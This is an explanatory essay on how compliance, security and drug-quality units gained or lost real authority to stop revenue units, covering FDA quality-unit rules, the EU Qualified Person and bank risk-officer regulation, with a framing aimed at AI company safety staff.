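# How compliance, information security and quality functions won or lost authority over revenue units, and what AI companies can take from it

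## What risk functions do and how they can gain authority

Most large companies employ people whose job is to limit harm. In a bank, they check that traders and lenders obey the law and do not run up losses the bank cannot absorb. In a technology company, they protect systems and data from intruders, and in a drug factory, they check the product before it reaches patients. These departments are called risk functions. The trading desks, production plants and product teams they check are called revenue units, because they make or sell what the company earns money from. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have safety staff in much the same position, who assess models that their colleagues want to release. These staff can learn from the long record of how people in the older professions gained authority or failed to.

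### The daily work

Compliance officers keep up with the law and advise colleagues on it, write policies, run audits and training, and investigate possible violations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*, a US government guide to the occupation. The United States had 436,400 of these jobs in 2025, about a third of them in government, and median pay was $80,730. Information security analysts watch networks for break-ins, search systems for weaknesses and help plan how to restore computer systems after a disaster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* reports 182,800 of these jobs in 2024 and median pay of $124,910. A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the firm's systems and data, often leads the security staff.

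Compliance officers advise and audit, and security analysts "recommend" improvements to management or senior technical staff. Neither list of typical duties includes stopping anything. By contrast, the US regulation *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives a drug maker's quality unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit's staff ordinarily spend their day going through batch records, because a companion eCFR rule, *Production record review*, requires them to review and approve those records before the plant releases a batch.

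### Why risk functions and revenue units conflict

The anthropologist Steven Sampson spent two years at training courses and conferences for ethics and compliance officers, and heard them complain that sales staff who live on commission are hard to reach. "How do you walk away from a sale?" they asked. In *The “Right Way”*, Sampson (2016) writes that some people in business regard compliance as an obstacle, and that the officers often lack the resources to make their programs work. When they ask for a new document system, they have to argue that it will bring a return, as the legal or computing department would. Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, found that firms had hired most ethics and compliance officers to answer doubts from outside, but that the officers then faced major doubts about their role from colleagues.

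The return is hard to show because a risk function succeeds when nothing goes wrong. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), which takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company, explains the mechanism behind this using more than a dozen case studies of attempts to improve how companies work. When managers press for more output, workers first give up breaks and then skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, but the equipment and the process deteriorate only later, when few people connect the damage with the pressure.

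Managers in this position overestimate how much their pressure makes people work harder. Suppose they need six more hours of productive work per person per week, and workers find two by cutting breaks and four by skipping maintenance. The managers credit all six to harder work, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by a factor of three. Firms then promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people promote others like themselves. Repenning and Sterman studied process improvement, so applying their account to compliance or security requires a small inference. Dropping a security check saves a product team time this week, and any resulting break-in may affect a different team.

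Even the numbers that risk functions do collect are hard to interpret. Many firms run a hotline for reporting misconduct, but a rise in calls could mean either that employees trust the program or that they are behaving worse. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of Treviño's co-authors, raised this question in an article from the University of Kansas (2017). Siemens, the German engineering group, received 653 compliance complaints or queries in 2014, and 195 of them led to disciplinary action, which fits either explanation. Chief information security officers (CISOs) have a similar problem, because other executives cannot see the threats for themselves. *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022), an interview study carried out in 2019 and 2020, compares the CISO to a soothsayer, who interprets dangers for the rest of the firm and whose own position is precarious.

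### Standing, formal authority and real authority

Standing is a risk function's practical ability to change or stop what a revenue unit wants to do. It differs from the authority shown on the organization chart. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority may lack real authority because they lack information. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows little about it will usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse.

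A risk function can have complete formal authority and very little real authority, as in this invented case. A software company's policy says that no product may launch without the approval of the head of security. She receives forty launches a month, most of them the afternoon before the date the sales team has promised to customers, and her three staff have time to examine four. She approves the other thirty-six based on what the product team has written. One month she refuses to approve a launch. The head of products calls the chief executive, the launch goes ahead, and nobody writes anything down.

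Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the person with the right to decide has probability E of learning enough to judge a proposal, and the proposer has probability e, then the proposer in effect decides with probability (1 − E) × e. With E at 0.1, as in the invented company, and e at 0.9, the proposer in effect decides 81 launches in 100. Overload and urgent deadlines both raise this figure. The result assumes that the two sides' interests overlap enough for an unexamined proposal to be worth accepting on average. A reviewer who expected unexamined launches to do more harm than good would do better to refuse them all, provided her refusals held.

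Someone can also have real authority without formal authority. A risk analyst who cannot approve or reject anything still has real authority if traders cut their positions after reading her report.

Outsiders rarely see decisions being made, so they need signs of a risk function's authority that they can check. Four useful signs are what the function can stop, who can overrule it, whether overruling leaves a record, and who sets its budget and pay. US prosecutors already ask about much of this when they decide how to treat a company under criminal investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to find out whether a company has a working program or only a "paper program", and one of its questions is whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. A company with no example needs to explain why, though the reason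 may be innocent, since revenue units sometimes drop plans they expect compliance to refuse.

When a refusal can be overruled, the rank of the person who can do so matters most. A refusal that only the board of directors can reverse carries more weight than one that the head of sales can reverse by telephone. The Justice Department approaches this through access, asking whether compliance staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers sit in on the meetings. A record matters because without one, overruling has no consequences for the person who does it. If the head of products in the invented company had been required to sign a page giving his reasons, he might have hesitated, and a later investigator would have had those reasons in writing. US drug rules similarly require manufacturers to investigate when a batch fails a specification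 or shows an unexplained discrepancy, and to record their conclusions in writing.

A risk function has to please whoever sets its budget and pay. Prosecutors compare the pay, rank and resources of compliance staff with those of other departments, and ask whether the company has refused compliance's requests for resources, and why. If the head of a trading desk helps set the bonus of the officer who checks that desk, the officer's formal powers may have little effect.

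Companies know these questions too. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) points out that firms can use the guidance, which first appeared in 2017, to judge how prosecutors would see them. Firms can therefore prepare the answers without changing how they make decisions, a practice called symbolic compliance. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal, had a prize-winning code of conduct. A code or an organization chart is much easier to produce for show than a case where compliance stopped a deal that a revenue unit wanted.

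### Ten tactics and a rival approach

Risk functions, and the lawmakers and directors who want them to be stronger, have tried many ways of raising their standing. Ten come up repeatedly:

1. A legal mandate is a law or regulation that requires a firm to have the function and sets out its powers.
2. A release veto is the right to keep a product from leaving the firm until the risk function approves it.
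3. A reporting line to the board lets the function take its warnings to directors, and have them set its budget and tenure, without going through the executives it checks.
4. Rank, pay and budget put the function's head on a level with the heads of revenue units and give the staff enough people and equipment to examine what reaches them.
5. Personal liability makes named executives or risk officers answer for a failure with their own money, career or freedom.
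6. Written risk acceptance is a signed record in which a named business owner takes responsibility for a known risk instead of fixing it.
7. Leverage from outsiders means using the demands of regulators, customers or insurers to get a change inside the firm.
8. Toolmaking is building and adapting the reports, models and metrics through which managers come to see risk.
9. Service and relationships means helping revenue units reach their goals safely, and knowing the people who decide well enough that they ask for advice early.
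10. Use of a crisis means asking for powers or money while a scandal or a large loss is still fresh in people's minds.

Several of these overlap. For example, a legal mandate gives the drug maker's quality unit its release veto. *How do risk managers become influential?*, a five-year study of two UK-based banks by Hall, Mikes and Millo, separates toolmaking from relationships, which can look similar, since a risk manager may be on good terms with every executive and still have no report that any of them uses.

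Outsiders have gained ways to press companies on compliance. Under US sentencing guidelines from 1991, a convicted company can get a lighter penalty if it had a sound compliance program, which gives its compliance officer a financial argument for the program. *Transforming Compliance* (Greenberg, 2014), the record of a meeting of directors, compliance officers and officials at the research organization RAND, describes two newer sources of pressure: contracts in which one business imposes compliance duties on another, and settlements that companies reach with the government.

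Personal liability can fall on the wrong person. Sampson mentions a compliance officer whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined $25,000 for failing to prevent embezzlement by the firm's president. The threat of such a penalty may make an officer more determined, but it may also lead good candidates to turn down the job, especially where they lack the power to stop the conduct they would be held responsible for.

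The rival approach is to leave risk with the revenue units. Its supporters can argue that the people who run a process know it best, and that a separate department lets everyone else stop thinking about harm. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management*, disagree with the common belief that control from the top stifles innovation. They think good risk management lets a firm take on riskier projects than it otherwise could. Many banks combine the two approaches in the three lines of defense, a model in which business units own their risks while other departments oversee and audit them.

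Repenning and Sterman's cases contain evidence both for and against leaving responsibility with the unit. Engineers in every company they studied hid serious design problems for fear of how managers would react, and at one firm they called the weekly progress review the "liars' club". One company responded to engineers' shortcuts by appointing "compliance managers" whose only job was to enforce its development process. More policing of people who already hide problems may teach them to hide the problems better, which favors leaving responsibility with the unit. But in the same study, production teams kept a line running while a fifth of its output was garbage, because stopping to fix it would have meant missing the day's target. Those teams knew about the problem and had the means to deal with it, but nobody had a reason to stop the line.

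### Why it is hard to show that a tactic worked

Firms choose their own structures for reasons connected with the harm that a researcher wants to measure. Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 to violating the US law against bribing foreign officials, and paid about $800 million in US penalties, including profits it had to give up. When Sampson wrote, it had over 600 compliance officers, against 500 at Coca-Cola and 240 at Johnson & Johnson. Someone who compared only staff numbers and past bribery might conclude that compliance officers cause corruption. A researcher could also give a powerful risk chief too much credit, because the cautious directors who appoint one may also avoid dangerous business. Sampson cites a survey by the Ethics Resource Center in which firms with ethics programs made 16 percent more profit over ten years than firms without them. The programs may have raised profits, or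 profitable firms may have been better able to afford them.

A second distortion comes from which cases people investigate. Prosecutors assess compliance programs during criminal investigations, and compliance officers learn partly from stories about firms that got caught. Nobody opens an inquiry into a bank because a risk officer talked a trading desk out of a bad position. Suppose investigators examine ten failed banks and find that in eight of them the head of risk reported to the head of trading. This is weak evidence that the reporting line contributed to the failures if the same is true of eight in ten banks that survived, and investigators studying failures have no reason to check the survivors.

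A failure does not prove that the program was bad, either. The Justice Department lets prosecutors credit a well-designed program that concentrates on the largest risks, even if it misses a violation. Firms also seldom change one thing at a time. After a scandal, a company may replace the head of compliance, double the budget and create a reporting line to the board within a few months, so even a clear improvement cannot be traced to any one of these changes.

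Some evidence avoids part of this problem. When a law imposes the same function on a whole industry, firms don't choose whether to have it, although there may then be no firms without it to compare. Researchers who spend years inside a bank can watch a particular report change a manager's mind, but they can study only a few banks this way, and only those that let them in.

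## Drug makers: quality units with a legal power to reject

US rules give a drug maker's quality unit the power to block a product's release. It is also the only department that the law requires a drug maker to have, as the consultant Susan Schniepp points out in *The Right Pieces for a Quality Program* (2019), an article in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology. Lawmakers and regulators built up the requirement over about forty years, and much of the early progress followed deaths.

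### From drug disasters to a legal veto

In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. A new drug law had been stuck in Congress, and *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) credits the deaths with hastening its passage in 1938. The law required makers of new drugs to show that the drugs were safe and to have adequate manufacturing controls, according to *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (Junod, 2004), a history of the early manufacturing rules by the historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A quality unit might not have prevented these deaths, because the poison was part of the recipe and even a batch that met its specification was deadly.

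The next disaster was a manufacturing error. In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company released tablets of the pneumonia drug sulfathiazole that contained the sedative phenobarbital. Junod puts the number killed or injured at over 300. US Deadly Events' *Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, a collection of press reports and later accounts, includes a newspaper count of 17 possible deaths by April 1941 and a later book's figure of at least 82. One lot reportedly averaged 350 milligrams of phenobarbital per tablet, more than twice the dose that puts people to sleep, and contained no sulfathiazole, which a basic identity test on the finished tablets would have caught.

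Winthrop also failed to tell the FDA promptly, and the agency's commissioner publicly complained about it. Hundreds of federal inspectors searched for the tablets, and by April 2 they and others had recovered about 280,000 of some 386,000. *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) traces modern manufacturing standards to this case, because the FDA then required detailed controls from Winthrop and every other producer of sulfathiazole.

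Congress gave the FDA a stronger basis for such demands. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* made a drug legally adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it fell short of "current good manufacturing practice", so the government no longer had to find anything wrong with the drug itself. The law also made regular inspections of drug plants mandatory, according to an FDA summary for consumers.

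The US government also controlled quality more directly, by certifying antibiotics batch by batch. The 1962 law extended this to all antibiotics for human use, though officials could exempt a maker that had produced fifty consecutive compliant batches within eighteen months. One FDA official wanted to certify every drug this way. His colleague Al Barnard thought certification was no better than any other system at ensuring perfect drugs, and wanted inspectors to stay in a plant long enough to learn whether its process gave consistent results. According to Junod, some inspections in the program that followed lasted nearly a year. For most drugs, the firm still decided whether to release a batch.

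The FDA's first manufacturing rules, published in the Federal Register (1963), did not mention a quality unit. A second competent person had to check each critical step. If a batch's yield differed significantly from the expected amount and nobody could explain why, "key personnel" had to prevent its distribution. The rules did not specify who these people were, so the manager responsible for shipping a batch on time could also be the one who had to stop it.

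The FDA made major revisions to its manufacturing rules in 1971 and 1978, according to a 1996 notice in the Federal Register. The 1978 version, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, gave a quality control unit final responsibility for certain decisions. The proposal had drawn about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents. Some respondents objected that it interfered with management's right to organize the firm. The FDA replied that managers could organize their companies as they liked, as long as some identifiable person or unit held the powers in the rule.

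### What the rule covers and what it leaves out

The rule is section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the current text in the eCFR has four clauses.

Clause (a) gives the unit its veto, which also covers containers and half-finished material. The unit may review production records to check that there were no errors, or that staff fully investigated any that occurred. The clause extends to drugs that another company makes under contract. In the 1970s, some commenters wanted contractors to release drugs themselves based on a certificate of analysis, but the FDA insisted that the decision belonged to the drug's owner.

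Under clause (b), the unit must have access to adequate laboratories, whether the firm's own or an outside contractor's. This gives the unit a source of information that production does not control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it makes it more likely that whoever has the right to decide knows enough to use that right.

Clause (c) lets the unit approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity, so it can act before production starts. Four commenters wanted the FDA to delete this clause, partly because other departments knew more about their own procedures. The FDA kept it but explained that engineers and scientists could still write the procedures. The quality unit's job was to make sure the procedures were appropriate and followed. For example, if the quality unit has already reviewed the procedure for small adjustments to a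 machine, a production worker may make one without asking.

Clause (d) requires the firm to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and to follow them. An inspector can then compare what staff do with what the firm has written down.

The rule does not specify whom the unit reports to, who sets its pay and budget, or who can dismiss its head. One commenter warned that firms could create a conflict of interest by placing the quality unit under production. The FDA disagreed, saying that the rules did not subordinate the unit's authority to anyone, but it added that they did not dictate a firm's structure. A production manager therefore has no right to overrule a rejection, but the rule does not prevent that manager from setting the quality head's bonus.

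A newer rule for medical gases such as oxygen goes a little further. The fifth clause of *Responsibilities of quality unit*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets quality staff do other jobs only if written controls keep those jobs from interfering with their quality duties or subordinating those duties to another unit. The clause does not mention pay. For ordinary drugs, the Code defines the quality unit as any person or group the firm designates, and in a very small company it may be one person.

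### One batch from raw material to release

Suppose a plant is about to make 20,000 bottles of cough syrup. The quality unit has already approved the recipe, the test limits and the cleaning instructions. The solvent, propylene glycol, arrives in drums. The laboratory has to test its identity because shipments sometimes contain diethylene glycol, the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. If the sample fails, the quality unit rejects the drums.

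Rejected material need not be destroyed, so production can send the drums back or look for another use with a different specification. It might also argue that the test was unnecessary. Wittman Pharma, which the FDA inspected in 2024, had not tested its propylene glycol for identity and replied that the rules did not require comprehensive testing. The FDA rejected this argument because the regulations require at least one identity test on every component, according to GMP Compliance's *Management circumvents Quality Department in Deviation Classification*.

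Operators begin mixing and filling with the drums that passed. They record each weight and step, and a second person checks the critical ones. The line fills 18,600 bottles, well below the expected yield, and nobody knows why. The firm must investigate, and the quality unit can hold the batch until the investigation is complete.

At this point, production's most effective response may be to dispute how serious the problem is. Firms classify deviations by severity, and a "minor" one may not require a root-cause investigation. When tablets at Wittman changed color, managers bypassed the quality unit and downgraded the deviation to minor, so nobody had to find the cause. Control over how a problem is classified can therefore matter as much as the power to reject the batch.

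The laboratory then tests the finished syrup and finds too little of the active ingredient. Production asks for another test, which is reasonable if the analyst made a mistake. But a firm can also keep testing until a sample passes. If a bad batch has a 20 percent chance of passing any single test, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five. *21 CFR 211.22(d)*, a guide to the rule by the consulting firm The FDA Group, quotes an FDA letter about a company that did something like this. When its products failed a test for camphor, the company sent more samples to the laboratory until some passed, then released the batches without investigating the failures.

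Suppose a reviewer in the quality unit finds that nobody signed the record for a batch of syrup to show that the mixing tank was cleaned. She refuses to release the batch. The production manager can look for other evidence that someone cleaned the tank. If she rejects the batch, he can propose reprocessing it, which the FDA allows if the plant's procedures do. He can also complain to the plant's director, who may remind her that a hospital chain is waiting for the order.

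The manager cannot lawfully ship the syrup without her approval, so if she does nothing, the bottles stay in the warehouse. Many risk functions lack this advantage. But it also gives everyone at the firm a reason to pressure her. Apart from the laboratory results, she relies on records that production wrote, so a falsified cleaning signature might have satisfied her.

A firm can approve every batch on paper and still avoid the argument by letting production staff do the reviewing. In its letter about the camphor tests, the FDA also complained that production workers were approving manufacturing steps and releasing batches.

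### The European Qualified Person

In the European Union, a named individual called the Qualified Person decides whether to release each batch. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, makes this person responsible for ensuring that the batch complies with the law and with the drug's marketing authorization. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes a passage from the directive under which this duty applies whatever the person's relationship with the company. The directive also requires the Qualified Person to certify each batch in a register, and it allows national authorities to suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties.

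Personal certification makes it harder for a firm to spread responsibility for a decision so widely that no one is accountable. It also gives the person certifying a good reason to refuse. A US quality manager who refuses a plant director can cite the rule, but a Qualified Person can add that signing could end her career, and the director cannot protect her from the regulator. The company may replace her, but it has to tell the authorities.

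This arrangement has drawbacks too. One person may certify work done in several plants and countries, and has to rely on other people's records. The company still pays her, and she might sign to keep her job. Her signature also makes it easy to blame her if something goes wrong, even if her superiors pushed her to sign.

In the 1970s, the FDA rejected a commenter's proposal for individual certification. It let management assign individual responsibilities and treated the quality unit's approval as sufficient. A simple comparison of recalls in Europe and the United States would not show which choice was better, because the two also differ in how they inspect plants and what they count as a recall.

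### Criminal liability for executives

US law holds individuals responsible in another way, by allowing executives to be convicted for their companies' violations. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug repackaging company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded products. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain over rodents in a food warehouse. He had argued that he relied on subordinates to deal with the problem.

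Under *Park*, prosecutors must show that a person's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct a violation, and that he failed to do so. They do not need to prove intent. A defendant can answer that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Many commenters on the 1978 rule asked the FDA to drop its statement on personal liability, or to limit it to deliberate violations or drugs that were actually contaminated. The FDA refused because Congress had purposely left such limits out of the law.

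This doctrine ties blame to authority. The compliance officer in Sampson's account was fined for failing to stop his company's president, but a quality manager whose warnings the chief executive ignored could at least argue that she was powerless. The chief executive would find that defense much harder to make. Ignorance does not protect him either, because prosecutors don't have to show what he knew, so he has reason to want bad news from the quality unit early. A quality head with a working veto has the authority to prevent a bad shipment, so she may also be liable if she approves one.

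The threat is weaker if prosecutors rarely use it. Arthur Beebe, a retired FDA regional director, said in a 1997 interview quoted by Junod that he had developed three prosecution cases during a short time in Boston in the 1950s. By 1997, he said, no district or region brought three in a year. The agency had moved toward letting firms correct problems first, and in Beebe's view it often gave them two or three chances.

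### How the FDA enforces the veto

The FDA inspects plants and gives each firm a list of what its investigators found. If the firm's reply is unsatisfactory, the agency can send a public warning letter. It can also ask a court to order the seizure of products or to stop a company from distributing them. Beebe helped develop the first case in which a court stopped distribution solely because a company had broken the manufacturing rules. The order covered more than 160 drugs and lasted until the company showed that it complied. Because the 1978 rule is binding, the government no longer has to bring expert witnesses to each trial to establish what good practice is.

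Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 135 inspection-based letters about drugs and biological products in the year to September 2025. Section 211.22, which covers quality units, was the most cited rule, appearing in 62 of them. The number of inspection-based letters has risen every year since 2022, when there were 74. This could mean that plants got worse or that the FDA got stricter or faster.

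A firm can have a quality unit and still release products it should have held, as a recent FDA letter to K.C. Pharmaceuticals shows. The California company makes sterile products sold without a prescription. Plants test a sterile filling line by running it with a liquid in which microbes grow, then checking for growth. K.C.'s line failed this test in June, September and November 2024, but the company kept making and releasing products, according to *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc. MARCS-CMS 729870* (2026). It started a recall in February 2026, almost twenty months after the first failure, and agreed to suspend production. The FDA had sent it an earlier warning letter in 2023.

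In the 2026 letter, the FDA told K.C. that its quality unit was "not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities" and that the firm must give the unit enough authority and resources. The agency had used similar words that January in *Signature Formulations, LLC MARCS-CMS 718093* (2026). Signature, an Arizona company, had recalled children's toothpaste and mouthwash because they might contain hormones. It had also replied to the inspection by denying that it made drugs. The FDA asked it for a plan to give its quality unit authority and resources, and for an account of how top managers support quality.

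The "and/or" in these letters makes them hard to use as evidence of how much authority quality units had, because managers may have overruled the quality staff or the staff may never have objected. *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a case in which investigators found insect larvae and heavy microbial contamination in an area meant for sterile work. The FDA faulted the quality unit for failing to reject a lot made there. Neither the K.C. letter nor the Signature letter specifies whom the head of quality should report to, although changing the reporting line might help if the problem was pressure from managers. Warning letters also leave out the batches that quality units elsewhere rejected.

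The FDA can put a foreign plant on import alert, which lets officials hold the company's products at the border without examining each shipment. In fiscal 2025 it sent 22 warning letters after requesting records remotely, and Hartmann and Oestreich found that all but two mentioned an import alert. One of those two went to a company in Puerto Rico, where import alerts don't apply. A foreign quality manager can easily explain this penalty to her superiors, since losing access to the US market may cost far more than one rejected batch.

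Recalls are weaker than a veto before release, which avoids the delay that can occur when the FDA has to persuade a company to act, as it does with most drug recalls. The FDA recommended a recall to Kenil Healthcare, an Indian company, on March 26, 2025. The company agreed two weeks later but didn't begin until April 24, after the FDA had tried several more times to reach it.

Some companies welcome strict enforcement. Richard Williams left the FDA in 1962 to join the drug company Richardson-Merrell, where he helped put the manufacturing rules into practice. He favored strict enforcement because his company was trying to comply and wanted its competitors to bear the same costs. With strict enforcement, the quality unit in such a company does not have to defend its budget against the argument that competitors spend less.

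### Whether inspection can create quality

Many people in the industry think a release veto can lead firms to treat quality as the quality unit's job. Mary Oates, a compliance consultant, told Pharmaceutical Technology that perhaps the biggest mistake is assuming that the quality unit is responsible for quality, because that responsibility belongs to manufacturing. Another consultant, Karen Ginsbury, complained that firms treat the unit as a kind of judge who decides whether a flawed batch is good enough. Production has less reason to prevent mistakes if it can rely on someone else to catch them.

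Testing at the end also misses a lot of contamination. If one bottle in a hundred is contaminated and the laboratory tests thirty bottles picked at random, it will find nothing wrong about 74% of the time (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). The FDA warned Signature that contamination is usually uneven and that tests on a small part of a batch may not reveal its true range. A quality unit that relied only on these tests would unknowingly approve many bad batches.

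In 1978 the FDA responded partly by bringing the quality unit in earlier, through its approval of procedures. The agency also redefined the unit to "be responsible for" quality control duties instead of performing them all, which left engineering to the engineers. In 2006 it published guidance on quality systems, the arrangements by which a company plans, makes, checks and improves its products. An FDA working group had compared the manufacturing rules with several existing models of such systems. The guidance treats quality as something a firm must build into the product, because it cannot rely on testing alone.

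The power to reject stays inside the company, but the quality unit that holds it should normally remain independent of manufacturing and product development, according to FDA guidance quoted in *Quality Unit Oversight Failures*, a practitioner's article on warning letters. One person may do both production and quality work only in very limited circumstances, and then someone outside production should periodically review the quality work. FDA guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does, so it only partly fills the gap the 1978 rule left about whom the quality unit reports to.

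ICH Q10, an international guideline from 2008, puts the ultimate responsibility for an effective quality system on senior management. Senior managers are expected to provide resources, review the system's performance, and make sure that quality problems quickly reach the right level of the company. Production is then responsible for making the drug properly, the quality unit can stop it, and executives answer for whether both have the means to do their jobs. This seems a better answer to the objection than removing the veto, since a plant that prevents most defects will still sometimes produce a bad batch while customers are waiting. But the claim that a veto makes production careless rests here on consultants' experience, and neither they nor the guidance compares plants with stronger and weaker quality units.

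## Banks: compliance departments and the three lines of defense

Bank compliance never gained a general veto like the quality unit's, because a large bank makes thousands of loans, trades and payments a day and no department could approve each one. A batch of cough syrup can wait in a warehouse until someone approves it. Regulators first required banks to have someone responsible for compliance, then over about thirty years added rules on rank, pay, access to directors and personal responsibility.

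### From a named officer to a chief risk officer

Rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 require US banks to report large cash transactions so that the government can trace criminal money. For years a bank could leave this work to its lawyers and branch managers. Then, on January 27, 1987, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, gave the banks it supervised three months to set up a written compliance program. The FDIC's *Guidelines for Monitoring Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1987) required each program to have internal controls, independent testing, training, and a named person to coordinate and monitor compliance day to day. The FDIC wanted a senior official to hold overall responsibility. Other federal regulators adopted nearly the same rule.

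This legal mandate was limited, because the four requirements did not include any power to refuse a customer or a transaction. Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for these programs in 1992 and made the programs mandatory for financial institutions in 2001, according to FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the act. In explaining its latest proposal, which came 39 years after the first rule, FinCEN calls the officer's authority, independence and access to resources critical. It also expects the officer to have enough stature to make decisions about the program.

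The US sentencing guidelines of 1991, which apply to companies of all kinds, give compliance staff leverage from outside the company through a scoring system. A judge starts with a base fine, then raises or lowers it according to the convicted company's culpability score, which starts at five points. An effective compliance program takes off three points. With no other adjustments, a company with a base fine of $50 million would face a fine of $50 million to $100 million without a program, and $20 million to $40 million with one. The discount matters only to a company that thinks a court might convict it. A 2010 amendment lets a company keep the discount even if senior people took part in the crime, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the head of compliance reports directly to the board.

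The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators whose standards national authorities adopt, published ten principles for bank compliance departments in 2005. The Committee wanted these departments to have formal status, access to any information they needed, and the right to go directly to the board. It also warned against tying compliance officers' pay to the results of the business they check, though it accepted bonuses based on the results of the whole bank. It did not require the head of compliance to be a member of senior management.

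In 2011 the committee published principles on operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The committee described the three lines of defense as common practice and expected a separate risk department to challenge the information that business units gave it. This gave the department a recognized reason to ask awkward questions and a role in building the measures and reports that a bank relies on, but not the authority to make final decisions.

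After the financial crisis, lawmakers and regulators raised the rank of risk management at large banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large US bank holding companies to have a risk committee on the board, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve used its powers under the act to require a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who oversees risk across the firm. The CRO reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so the directors can hear a warning even if the chief executive ignores it.

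The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further that year with its "heightened standards" for banks that have at least $50 billion in assets. These guidelines settle several matters that the US drug rule leaves open. The board or its risk committee approves the hiring, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, and no head of a business unit may oversee the risk department. Risk staff must also tell the chief executive and directors about significant cases where their assessment differs from a business unit's. A manager who overrules them may therefore have to explain the decision to the board.

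### Personal responsibility in the UK

British lawmakers relied more on personal liability. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators approve people before they take certain top jobs, including chief risk officer and head of compliance. Each person has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has applied to some firms since 2016 and to others since 2019, according to *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026).

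This should help a compliance officer who has warned a sales director about a product, because a director who ignored her will find it hard to argue later that he took reasonable steps. It can also make him care more about having evidence of those steps than about the risk itself. Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, writes that senior managers have concentrated on getting clean audit reports since the regime arrived and firms changed how they pay staff. Firms often judge managers by the number of audit findings, which gives managers a reason to treat the people who write the findings as opponents. Turner is a compliance consultant describing what she has seen, and she does not measure how common this is.

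### How the rules stand after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). This would reduce the number of covered organizations from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards*. The OCC wants to reduce the burden on banks and concentrate on those that pose the greatest danger to the banking system. It could still apply the standards to a smaller bank it considered highly complex or risky. If it adopts the change, most of the banks now covered could let executives set the CRO's pay without asking the board. The Federal Reserve's separate CRO requirement would not change.

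A rule that took effect on November 2, 2026 may matter more to the daily work of compliance and risk staff. It limits when OCC and FDIC examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to correct. They may now do so only for a violation of banking law or for a practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners can still mention smaller weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank decides whether to act on them and need not show them to its board. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

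Suppose a risk manager thinks a lending unit keeps poor records of why it approves exceptions. Before the change, she could warn the unit's head that examiners would probably raise this formally and that the directors would then ask about it. She can no longer give that warning unless the poor records could cause material losses. A compliance officer who can point to a broken law has lost much less leverage. The reform's supporters reasonably argue that examiners who criticize documentation may push a bank into producing more documents without making it any safer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the new limits, which she fears could obstruct oversight of risks from artificial intelligence.

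FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would reduce outside pressure on anti-money-laundering programs in a similar way. Banks would still need a compliance officer, who would have to be in the United States. But once a bank had set up a suitable program, FinCEN would generally act only against a significant or systemic failure to carry it out, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The board or senior management could approve the program, whereas a 2024 proposal that FinCEN has withdrawn would have required the board to approve and oversee it. FinCEN argues that banks know their own risks best and should be free to spend less effort on low-risk customers.

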